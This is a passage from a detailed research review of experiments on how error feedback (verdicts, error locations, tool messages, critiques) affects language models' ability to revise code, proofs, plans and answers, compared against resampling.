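| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Tests | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Static analysis helped by 5.6 points in this system. It inspected code the agent had just edited, so it could catch mistakes the edit introduced, which are closer to the kind of error such a tool detects well. Adding it to the tests brought no further gain in solved problems. The 1.6-point difference between tests alone and both tools is two failures out of 123. Static analysis did reduce the rate at which runs hit errors, from 1.0% to 0.2%, and Maddila and colleagues chose the combination for production.

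The five-run column serves as a resampling baseline. Five runs without feedback solved 46.3% of the problems in about 34 steps, while one run with test feedback solved 43.9% in about 12. The test feedback therefore did more than give the agent extra attempts, although the same tests were again used to judge success.

Passing the tests was also not enough in practice. In a three-month trial, human engineers accepted 31.5% of the patches they reviewed, all of which had passed the tests, static analysis and a model acting as judge. Some rejections may have been unrelated to correctness, but engineers also complained that some fixes were only partly right.

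*YATE* (2025) found a different ranking in another task, where models write unit tests and then repair the ones that fail to compile or run properly. Information related to compilation, such as which classes a test depends on, helped more than coverage reports. These reports show which lines of the program the tests ran, but can mislead a model about why a line never ran. The ranking of tools in FeedbackEval therefore depends as much on the errors in its programs as on the tools themselves.

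### From the symptom to the cause

Even a relevant error message may describe only a symptom of the bug. *CausalRepair* (2026) varied how much of a failing test its model was shown. The full system showed only the parts of the test relevant to the failure and repaired 313 bugs. Showing just the failing line and the error message reduced the number of repairs by 38.3%, because the model could no longer infer what the test was for. Showing the whole test reduced it by 10.0%, which the paper attributes to irrelevant code.

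*RefactorAssist* (2026) repairs faulty attempts to restructure code. It tested combinations of the error log, the list of code changes and another model's explanation of the failure, and using all three gave the highest repair rates. The quality of the explaining model strongly affected the results. So a tool's accurate report and a model's interpretation can complement each other, if the interpretation is good.

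Proof checkers show the gap between verdict and diagnosis most clearly, since their verdicts are sound. When a proof fails, Lean returns an error message, the line, and the "goal state", a record of what the proof still has to establish at that point. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, damaged correct proofs in known ways and gave this information to several models. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialized in formal proofs, had one attempt at each repair:

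| What was wrong with the proof | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Wrong tactic (a command that carries out a type of proof step) | 34.2% |
| Several wrong lines at the end | 32.6% |
| One wrong line | 28.5% |
| A similar but unsuitable theorem | 23.0% |

Wang and colleagues note that a wrong theorem may cause an error only later in the proof, far from the place that needs changing. That would help explain the low repair rate, though the models also have to find the right theorem.

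Another model, DeepSeek, repaired 29% of the proofs when given written explanations from a small model trained on this kind of error, compared with 4% when the explanations came from the same small model before training. The 29% was higher than either model achieved alone. The Lean message was the same whether or not the small model had been trained, so its usefulness depended on how well a model could interpret it.

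In full theorem-proving systems, the gain from error messages can look small because the success rate without them is already high. The model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reads Lean's messages and revises its own proofs. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), the 32B version solved 88.1% of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem, and 90.4% when it could also revise. Revision takes extra computation, so comparing equal numbers of attempts is not quite a fair test against resampling. Wang and colleagues cite a more favourable estimate from earlier work, that revision with Lean's messages was 32 to 128 times as efficient as independent attempts.

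### Search engines, interpreters and toxicity scores

No tool can check facts or tone the way Lean checks proofs. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) tested available tools in a correction loop that needs no training. The model calls a tool chosen for the task and writes a critique that includes the tool's output. It then rewrites its answer, unless its critique concludes that the answer is correct.

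For factual questions, the model searched Google. It wrote a query, received up to 400 characters from the top result, and could repeat this up to seven times. For math problems, a Python interpreter returned either an error message or the program's result. For offensive text, Perspective API returned a score and the worst attribute, as in "39% toxicity of insult".

Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools, leaving the model to supply the evidence or the score itself. These are the results for ChatGPT in early 2023:

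| Task | First answer | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (word overlap with the right answer, average of three sets) | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K, school math (% correct) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP, short math problems (% correct) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP, math problems with tables (% correct) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Toxic text in at least one of 25 attempts (%) | 19.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |

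Search accounted for most of CRITIC's gain on factual questions. With GPT-3.5, its loop gave no average gain without search. ReAct, which searches while composing the answer, scored 8.2 points lower than CRITIC with ChatGPT and the same search tool, so access to information was not the whole explanation. Searching for evidence about a finished draft seems to have been more useful than searching while writing it.

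Gou and colleagues also compared the critiques with resampling, using an oracle in both cases. The share of exact answers was 3.3 points higher with critiques than with resampling for ChatGPT and 4.5 points higher for GPT-3.5, though resampling did better on one of the three datasets with ChatGPT. This is better evidence that the content of feedback matters than MAF's oracle results, which had no resampling baseline.

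The interpreter contributed much less, between 1.2 and 2.0 points with ChatGPT. Most of the 14-point gain on TabMWP appeared without it. That fits the table of tools, because a program that sets up the wrong calculation usually runs without an error. The interpreter's output can still help if the model notices that it is absurd.

The toxicity result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret, because Perspective API both supplied the feedback and scored the final text. The experiment shows that a model can lower its toxicity score when given that score, which is useful if the score measures offensiveness well. Any offensive text that the service misses would be missed in both the feedback and the evaluation.

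### A bank of partial critics

If no tool covers every kind of error, a system can use several and accept an answer only when all of them accept it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system for planning. A language model suggests plans, and several critics check them. "Hard" critics check correctness, including timing, resources and whether each action is possible. "Soft" critics check qualities such as style or the user's preferences, and only these can be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections into one message for the model's next attempt.

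Each critic can vouch for a plan only on the constraints it checks. If all the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs satisfies all the constraints they cover, but the model may never find such a plan. With a plan validator as critic, success rose to 82% in a block-stacking puzzle, but only to about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the proposal to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. With up to ten rounds of feedback, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. GPT-3.5's rose from 0% to 5.0% with all the critics. It reached 2.8% with only the commonsense critics, which check, for example, that the restaurants vary, 1.6% with only the critics for hard constraints such as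 the budget, and 1.1% with only the format critics.

The order is plausible, but on 180 requests these four results represent about nine, five, three and two successful plans. Removing a critic also takes away its comments and means the loop can stop at a plan that the critic would have rejected. The critics reuse the benchmark's own scoring rules, so the loop operates in the oracle setting. Without a resampling baseline, it is unclear how much of the rise to 20.6% came from the comments.

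A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), found that acting on an objection directly can work better than passing it on to the model. In one example, the critics report that a hotel breaks its minimum-stay rule and that a breakfast does not appear in the data. When the system also deleted rejected hotels from the list of options, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's rate barely changed. In a separate test on scheduling meetings, GPT-4o-mini did consistently better with the critics' full messages, which described actual clashes in people's calendars, than with a bare verdict. This is the reverse of the result for static analysis in FeedbackEval.

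*TriFlow* (2025) has since surpassed those success rates, solving 91.1% of the same 180 requests with GPT-4o. It used separate stages for retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement.

Feedback from an incomplete bank of critics can make parts of a plan worse. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) tested refinement on TravelPlanner with feedback about the budget alone. The share of plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 50% to 60%, but the share of individual commonsense constraints satisfied fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. With feedback on every constraint, the hard-constraint result was the same and the commonsense figure rose to 91.9%. Fully successful plans rose from 25% to 35% with budget feedback alone and from 20% to 45% with feedback on every constraint. The different starting points show that the measurements are noisy, and the sample may be as small as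 20 plans, since every whole-plan result is a multiple of 5%. Still, the fall in commonsense constraints satisfied is what one would expect if the refiner corrects the cost by changing hotels and restaurants while no critic checks the rest of the trip.

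## Does saying what is wrong work better than saying only that something is wrong?

Saying what is wrong sometimes works better, with a benefit ranging from nothing to about 33 percentage points. To measure that benefit, an experiment has to separate the effect of a comment's content from the effects of extra attempts and of hints at the answer. Hints are a concern because in several of the experiments with large gains, whoever wrote the feedback had seen the correct solution.

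### Specific and generic comments in Self-Refine

In an early comparison on three of their tasks, Madaan and colleagues had the model revise its drafts with Self-Refine's usual specific comments, with generic comments produced by different prompts, and with no comments. For a slow program, a specific comment was to avoid repeated calculations in the loop, and a generic one was to improve the efficiency of the code.

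| Task | Specific comments | Generic comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs (% improved) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text (preference score) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (preference score) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific comments did best on every task, but they beat generic comments by a large margin only on the sentiment task. For acronyms, generic comments produced 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained with specific ones. The test also changes several things at once. The specific comment about the loop identifies where the problem is and proposes a change, while the generic one only restates the goal.

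In 33% of the successful revisions that Madaan and colleagues examined, the refiner fixed the answer even though the feedback was partly incorrect. Self-Refine had barely helped in math because its feedback did not reliably identify wrong answers. When an outside source could identify them, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also checked whether extra attempts could explain their results. People compared one Self-Refine output with four fresh outputs from ChatGPT and preferred the refined one to all four. This is good evidence that refinement works better than extra attempts on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. Extra attempts are a much stronger alternative to refinement when a program can check the answer.

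### Three levels of detail from a sound verifier

Stechly and colleagues directly compared feedback against extra attempts, using GPT-4 and 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph coloring, described earlier, requires connected points to have different colors. Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised.

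After each wrong answer, a sound verifier returned one of three messages:

- Bare verdict: the answer is wrong.
- First error: for example, two connected points are both red, or the expression equals 12 and not 24.
- All errors: every conflict in the coloring, or every faulty step in the plan.

GPT-4 could read all its earlier attempts and the messages about them, and had up to 15 rounds. The resampling runs used the same verifier, but GPT-4 saw no messages or earlier attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

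| Problem | First answer | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 resamples | 25 resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often wasn't sensitive to how detailed the feedback was, and that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Three of the four rows support this conclusion. In graph coloring, for example, GPT-4 scored between 37% and 40% whether it was told only that its answer was wrong, told a specific error, or resampled 15 times.

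Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 60% for a bare verdict and 68% for 15 resamples. With 100 problems, the 27-point gap between naming the error and giving a bare verdict is far too large to be due to chance, while the gaps between kinds of feedback in the other rows could easily be due to chance. The paper's text describes the differences between kinds of feedback as very small, but that isn't true of Blocksworld.

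The extra guesses helped little without the verifier. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems and 42% of the Blocksworld problems, about the same as with its first answers.

Resampling also takes less compute per attempt because its prompt never grows. In the feedback loop, the fifteenth prompt contains 14 earlier attempts, and the 15 prompts together contain 0 + 1 + … + 14 = 105 copies of earlier attempts. Stechly and colleagues therefore also report results for 25 resamples, which beat every kind of feedback on all the puzzles except Blocksworld.

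### How far can repeated attempts go?

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 problems on its first attempt. If it had a 5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 15 attempts would solve about 54% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁵). It actually solved 28%.

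The formula overestimates because problems differ in difficulty. Take two problems, one with p = 0.10 and one that the model can never solve. The average is still 0.05, but 15 attempts solve the first with a probability of 79% and the second with a probability of zero, so the expected share is only 40%. For N problems with chances p₁, …, p_N, the expected share is

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the first formula, because the curve flattens as p rises.

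Five successes in 100 give only a rough estimate of p. If p were 2% for every problem, we would expect 26% to be solved within 15 attempts and 40% within 25, close to the measured 28% and 42%. But we would also expect 95% to be solved within 150 attempts, and Stechly and colleagues measured 70% on the same problems, so the problems must differ in difficulty.

Feedback improves on resampling only if it raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, on the problems that resampling leaves unsolved. If p is 0.30, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 99.5% of the time, so feedback can add almost nothing. If feedback raises p from 0.01 to 0.10, the chance of success within 15 attempts rises from 14% to 79%.

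In Blocksworld, 25 resamples left 28 problems unsolved, while feedback naming the first error left only 13. Feedback therefore solved at least 15 problems that resampling missed. Another 25 resamples might have solved some of these, but the feedback loop used at most 15 attempts.

### Why detail helped with Blocksworld

A precise message helps only if the refiner can work out what to do about it. Mystery Blocksworld is a useful comparison because it differs from ordinary Blocksworld only in its names. In one of the verifier's messages, the action "succumb object a" is invalid because it requires "pain object a" to be true. In the ordinary version, the message would be roughly that the model can't put down a block it isn't holding. With such messages, GPT-4 solved 87% of the ordinary problems and 8% of the disguised ones. The disguised puzzle was also harder to begin with, so the names affected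 more than the use of feedback.

When feedback on a graph coloring names two connected points that share a color, the obvious repair is to change the color of one of them. That can create a new conflict with a third point, so the feedback gives little guidance towards a coloring that works for the whole graph.

The Game of 24 has a similar problem. In one run in the paper's appendix, the numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6, and 6 × 4 × 1 × 1 would have solved it. Late in the run, the verifier correctly reported that three successive attempts came to 15, 18 and 17, but knowing that an expression equals 17 doesn't show which change would make it 24.

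An earlier feedback message in the same run was harmful. GPT-4 had written the correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but put a sentence about division by zero before it. The verifier, which is sound only for answers it can parse, rejected the reply as malformed, apparently because the instructions asked for the answer first. GPT-4 then dropped the "× 1", which left the expression one number short.

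### Do newer models make better use of comments?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested Llama and Claude models on nine tasks, with up to ten attempts per problem. They compared three levels of feedback on the Llama models:

- Bare verdict: the answer is wrong.
- Self-written comments: the model analyzes its own wrong answer after seeing the correct one.
- Comments from a stronger model: GPT-4.1 mini does the same.

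Both kinds of comment also used a worked solution where the dataset had one. This is the oracle setting, but it applied equally to all three levels.

Results improved with each level. The next table shows how much higher final accuracy was with GPT-4.1 mini's comments than with a bare verdict. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on GPQA (points) |
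|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the percentage gains look more precise than they are. A gain of 33.3 points is ten problems. Still, all three models gained at least eight problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A bigger concern is that the bare verdict was a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues ran the Llama models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output every time. A verdict adds little to the prompt, so the model may well repeat its mistake, whereas resampling normally uses a higher temperature to produce varied answers. In a separate test, they raised the temperature, drew 25 answers per round and discarded any that had already failed. This improved results further, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem. They did not test resampling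 without comments, so the 33 points can't all be counted as a gain over extra attempts.

The repetition of rejected answers is clearest on GPQA. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would score 100% by the fourth attempt. With ten attempts, Llama-4-Maverick scored about 86% when told only whether each answer was right, and 96.5% when given comments. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept choosing one or two options after being told that they were wrong.

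Models still made many errors even with the best comments. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy a model would reach on each task if it made full use of all the feedback. After ten attempts, the best models were 15 to 25 points below that ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds.

To find out why, they had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the model's failure to use good feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. In Self-Refine, most failures came from faulty feedback by a model that didn't have the correct answer, but when feedback is reliable, the main obstacle is getting the model to use it.

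Some of this "resistance" may still come from weak comments. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-4-Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and wrongly chooses wheat. The comment advises it to review the historical timeline and identify the earliest crop with dramatic yield improvements. This implies that wheat is wrong but gives no fact that points to another crop, and the model chooses wheat again.

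Jiang and colleagues could not find what caused the resistance. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted it, and different models kept failing on different questions.

### What happens when the checker can be wrong?

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) compared levels of detail in feedback without an oracle. The checker was GPT-4o with a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, and revised only those the checker rejected. The checker judged 85% of answers correctly on MATH (competition problems), 77% on ProverQA (logic puzzles) and 84% on StrategyQA (questions that combine several facts).

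GPT-4o either wrote a new solution after seeing the feedback or edited the old one. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which GPT-4o resampled answers until the checker accepted one or GPT-4o reached a limit.

| Method | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| New solution, bare verdict | 69.7 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
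| New solution, with the reason for the error | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| New solution, with the reason and a suggested fix | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Edited solution, bare verdict | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Edited solution, with the reason for the error | 72.3 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Edited solution, with the reason and a suggested fix | 72.6 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| Resampling with the same checker | 74.0 | 77.3 | 86.0 |

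More detailed feedback helped whenever GPT-4o wrote a new solution. On MATH, adding the reason for the error raised its score by 5.2 points, although adding a suggested fix as well then lowered it by 1.5. When GPT-4o edited its old solution, detail helped slightly on MATH but hurt on the other two tasks. On ProverQA, GPT-4o scored one point below its first answers with the full feedback, compared with two points above them with a verdict alone.

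The checker was wrong about nearly a quarter of the logic puzzles, which may explain why editing did worse than starting again. If the checker rejects a correct answer and gives a reason, a model editing that answer has a specific part to change for the worse, whereas a model that starts again can still reach the correct answer. Han and colleagues don't test this explanation. They attribute the weaker results for editing to the difficulty of correcting an answer that is already wrong.

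In this experiment, detailed comments did better than a bare verdict, but hardly better than resampling, which means asking the model again. Resampling scored within a point of the best feedback result on every task and needed only 1.3 to 1.6 samples per question on average.

### The fix, the problem, or only "wrong"

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, controlled which errors the answers contained. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly on code, math and logic, and used Gemini 3 Flash to plant an error in each one by reversing a cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping a name or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users lost its condition, so it would delete all users.

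Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three versions of a user's complaint. One explained how to fix the error, one described the problem without giving a fix, and one said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether they had repaired the planted error, and its decisions agreed well with human annotators' (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The table shows how often the repairs succeeded.

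| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B with no feedback and with the fix, which is a similar gain.)

Telling the models only that something was wrong produced about a third of the total gain for both. Describing the problem raised that share to 70% for Gemini but only 53% for Qwen, the smaller model. Qwen therefore depended more on being given the fix, and even then it failed to correct about a fifth of the errors.

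Every answer was faulty, as in FeedbackEval, which makes feedback that says only that an answer is wrong look more effective than it is. The errors were also small changes to otherwise good answers, so they are easier to fix than a solution that takes the wrong approach from the start.

Real complaints produced similar results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 examples of user feedback from recorded conversations, after filtering out complaints that reflected only personal preferences. Feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are much less reliable, because the automatic judge's agreement with annotators was only 0.24.

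### A judge that misses the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare two revisions of each faulty answer, one made with feedback and one made without, and choose the better one or declare a tie. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the revision made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, even though the revisions made without feedback repaired fewer errors.

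This might be reasonable where both revisions had fixed the error and one was better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had repaired the error and the other had not:

| Source of the errors | Judge chose the repaired answer: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge chose the repaired answer: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | 34% | 54% |

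In the remaining cases, the judge either preferred the unrepaired answer or called a tie. The judge could detect the errors, since a model judge chose the original answer at least 96% of the time when comparing it with a corrupted version that differed only in the planted error. But a revision changes more than the error, and the judge appears to give too much weight to style.

The judge was also less reliable on errors that a similar model couldn't repair unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. A model judge is therefore most likely to overlook the value of feedback in the cases where it helps most.

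If an experiment uses a model's preferences to measure whether feedback helps, a finding that detailed comments don't help could mean that the model missed the repairs. Experiments that use tests or known answers, including those of Stechly and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, don't have this problem.

### Does the feedback give away the answer?

Those experiments have a different weakness if the feedback writer knows the solution. Feedback can then raise the score by explaining the mistake or by revealing part of the answer, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

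Jiang and colleagues told the reviewer not to reveal the answer, and they used a filter to replace the correct final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared. In multiple-choice questions, the filter masked the letter of the correct option. The reviewer's comments could still include detailed steps towards the solution.

Such a filter can still leave the answer easy to work out. In the apple problem from earlier, a comment might read, "Leave out the peaches and add Elsa's 5 apples to Anna's 7. The final answer is [masked]." The filter has removed the 12, but the model only has to add 5 and 7 to get it. In their multiplication tasks, Jiang and colleagues also masked the intermediate products so that the model couldn't simply add them up. But on AIME, where the gains were largest, the reviewer had a full worked solution and the filter left the intermediate steps in place.

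Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because models that copied the solution would not have stayed 15 to 25 points below the ceiling. But the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from understanding the mistake. One test would be to give the same comment to a copy of the model that had never seen the wrong answer. If the copy did just as well, the comment worked as a hint, and its diagnosis of the error was unnecessary.

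In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the feedback leaks the answer by design. The model that planted the error also wrote the feedback, and the most detailed level of feedback states the correction. The middle level describes only the problem, so it is a better measure of the effect of diagnosis. It beat feedback that said only that something was wrong by 3.1 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Qwen, much smaller gains than the full correction produced. Even the middle level depends on a reviewer that knows exactly where the error is.

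### When the content helps

Blocksworld provides the cleanest evidence for detailed feedback because its verifier needs only the puzzle's rules and the proposed plan, so it has no correct plan to leak. Its message identified a step that GPT-4 had got wrong, and GPT-4 had enough knowledge of blocks to change it.

*FLARE* (2026) reports similar evidence from programming. Its system predicts which line of a faulty program is suspicious and adds that line to the feedback from running the code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised the success rate from 50.3% to 54.9% with a search budget of one, and from 58.3% to 65.1% with a budget of ten. The gain grew from 4.6 to 6.8 percentage points with the larger budget, which suggests that identifying the suspicious line did more than save the model a few attempts.

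Detail adds less when a bare verdict is enough to guide the next attempt. *GraphInstruct* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini produce graphs that met a list of constraints, with three rounds in every condition. Quality was 0.749 with plain retries, 0.795 with a bare verdict, 0.802 when the feedback named the category of constraint that had failed, and about 0.810 when it also gave the expected and observed values. The paper concludes that more detailed error feedback is the main source of improvement, but the bare verdict alone produced about 75% of the gain over plain retries.

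In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), describing the error in a database query worked better than saying only that the query was wrong. When the feedback gave little more than a verdict, accuracy on two benchmarks was 61.0% and 90.7%. It rose to 64.7% and 92.5% when the feedback described the kind of misunderstanding, such as a mismatched entity type, and rose further when the feedback pointed to the faulty part of the query. The most detailed feedback also led to more revisions, 3.1 on average compared with 2.3, so extra attempts may explain some of the improvement.

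A comment also has to preserve the information that identifies the cause. *MoMHa* (2026) had a model improve the program that surrounds another language model and controls its calls. The best accuracy was 41.0% when the improving model saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw a written summary, and 57.0% when it saw full records of each run. The paper's explanation is that the summaries hid which call had failed. This finding comes from a single synthetic task, but it is consistent with FeedbackEval, where static analysis warnings did worse than a bare verdict. More text can also do harm. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found that revision harmed translations less when the feedback carried less information.

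Feedback can help less when the refiner is strong enough to fix errors without it or too weak to use it. Gemini 3 Flash could repair most planted errors unaided, so feedback could add less for it than for Qwen3-8B. When Madaan and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, correct feedback that they had written in advance, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation instead. In *MathConstruct*, two stronger models also differed in how much they benefited from messages about answers that the benchmark's parser couldn't read. The messages raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points but didn't make QwQ's answers any easier to parse.

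## Can models find and name their errors, and does the name help beyond the location?

The best recent models can find the first error in most short solutions, though other recent models rarely do. Naming the kind of error is harder than detecting it. In tests from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 detected about nine errors in ten but named only a third to a half of them correctly. Telling a model where an error is helps it correct the error. Naming the error may help further, but most experiments supply the name with the location or an explanation, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

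### Is the weak point finding errors or fixing them?

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could lose accuracy when they corrected themselves without access to the known answers. Either the models couldn't find their errors, or they couldn't fix the ones they found. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and concluded that the bottleneck was the feedback. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled a model to correct itself on general tasks. Correction worked with reliable external feedback, after training on many examples, and on a few unusual tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts that a model can check one by one.

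Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, tested finding wrong answers separately from diagnosing and correcting them. They trained two small models, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B, to write a critique of a wrong answer and then a corrected version. A separate verifier decided which answers needed correcting. The trained models did 14.6% better on average than the original ones when GPT-4 was the verifier, but they struggled when the verifier was trained from the same small model. GPT-4 supplied only a verdict, so the small models could diagnose and fix some of their own errors once they knew which answers were wrong.

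The small models still had difficulty diagnosing errors. To produce training data, Zhang and colleagues had each model compare a wrong solution with a correct one and explain the errors. They kept a critique only if it had the right format and led the same model to the right answer. Of the critiques of school math solutions, 25.5% of LLaMA's and 8.8% of Gemma's passed. Many failed on format alone, but about 60% of LLaMA's correctly formatted critiques did not lead to a correct revision.

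### Correcting an error once its place is known

The best-known evidence that finding errors is harder for models than correcting them comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn and labeled the first mistake in each. The solutions cover five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order.

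In one example, the model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", which counts as a mistake even though the final answer has all four words in the right order.

At least three people labeled each solution in four of the tasks, while a program labeled most of the bracket solutions. The people almost always agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 for every task (1 is perfect agreement).

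Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, gave the exact location of the mistake, or correctly reported none, for 52.9% of the solutions when it judged each step with a yes or no. That fell to 39.8% when it read the whole solution and gave a single answer. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, its score rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on shuffled objects but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Across the models, more elaborate checking also led to more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because every extra judgment is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

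They then used the human labels to test correction. The model kept the steps before the mistake, rewrote the faulty step with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then completed the solution. For comparison, they repeated this from a randomly chosen location. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
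|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

PaLM 2 fixed between 7 and 24 percentage points more wrong answers with the true error location than with a random one. It had no error type or explanation, so this tests the effect of location alone. The method is closer to resampling than to feedback, because the model never read a comment. Tyen and colleagues didn't compare it with resampling the whole answer, and the gain over doing that may be smaller than the gain over random locations.

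Some right answers became wrong even when the model had perfect information about mistakes. The model left a solution alone if it had no mistake, so these losses came from cases like the word list, where a faulty step had led to a correct answer. Such cases were common in logical deduction, where at least 39 of the 45 right answers contained a mistake. The samples are small, however, and the 11.1% in word sorting amounts to five answers.

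Whether correction helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a share *a* of the answers is right, and correction fixes a share *g* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *l* of the right ones, the new accuracy is

a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

For shuffled objects, g is 0.439 and l is 0.067. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is g / (g + l), or about 87%. These figures assume that g and l are the same at every level of accuracy, though a more accurate model would probably have fewer right answers reached through faulty steps.

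Error locations can help even when some are wrong. In simulations with imperfect checkers, gains exceeded losses on most tasks once the checker was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth found mistakes better than PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%.

### How well do newer models locate errors?

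Models still had trouble finding errors unaided after 2024. *RefineBench* (2025) had 34 models revise their answers over several turns without being told what was wrong, and most had not improved substantially by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were exceptions in law, where they did improve.

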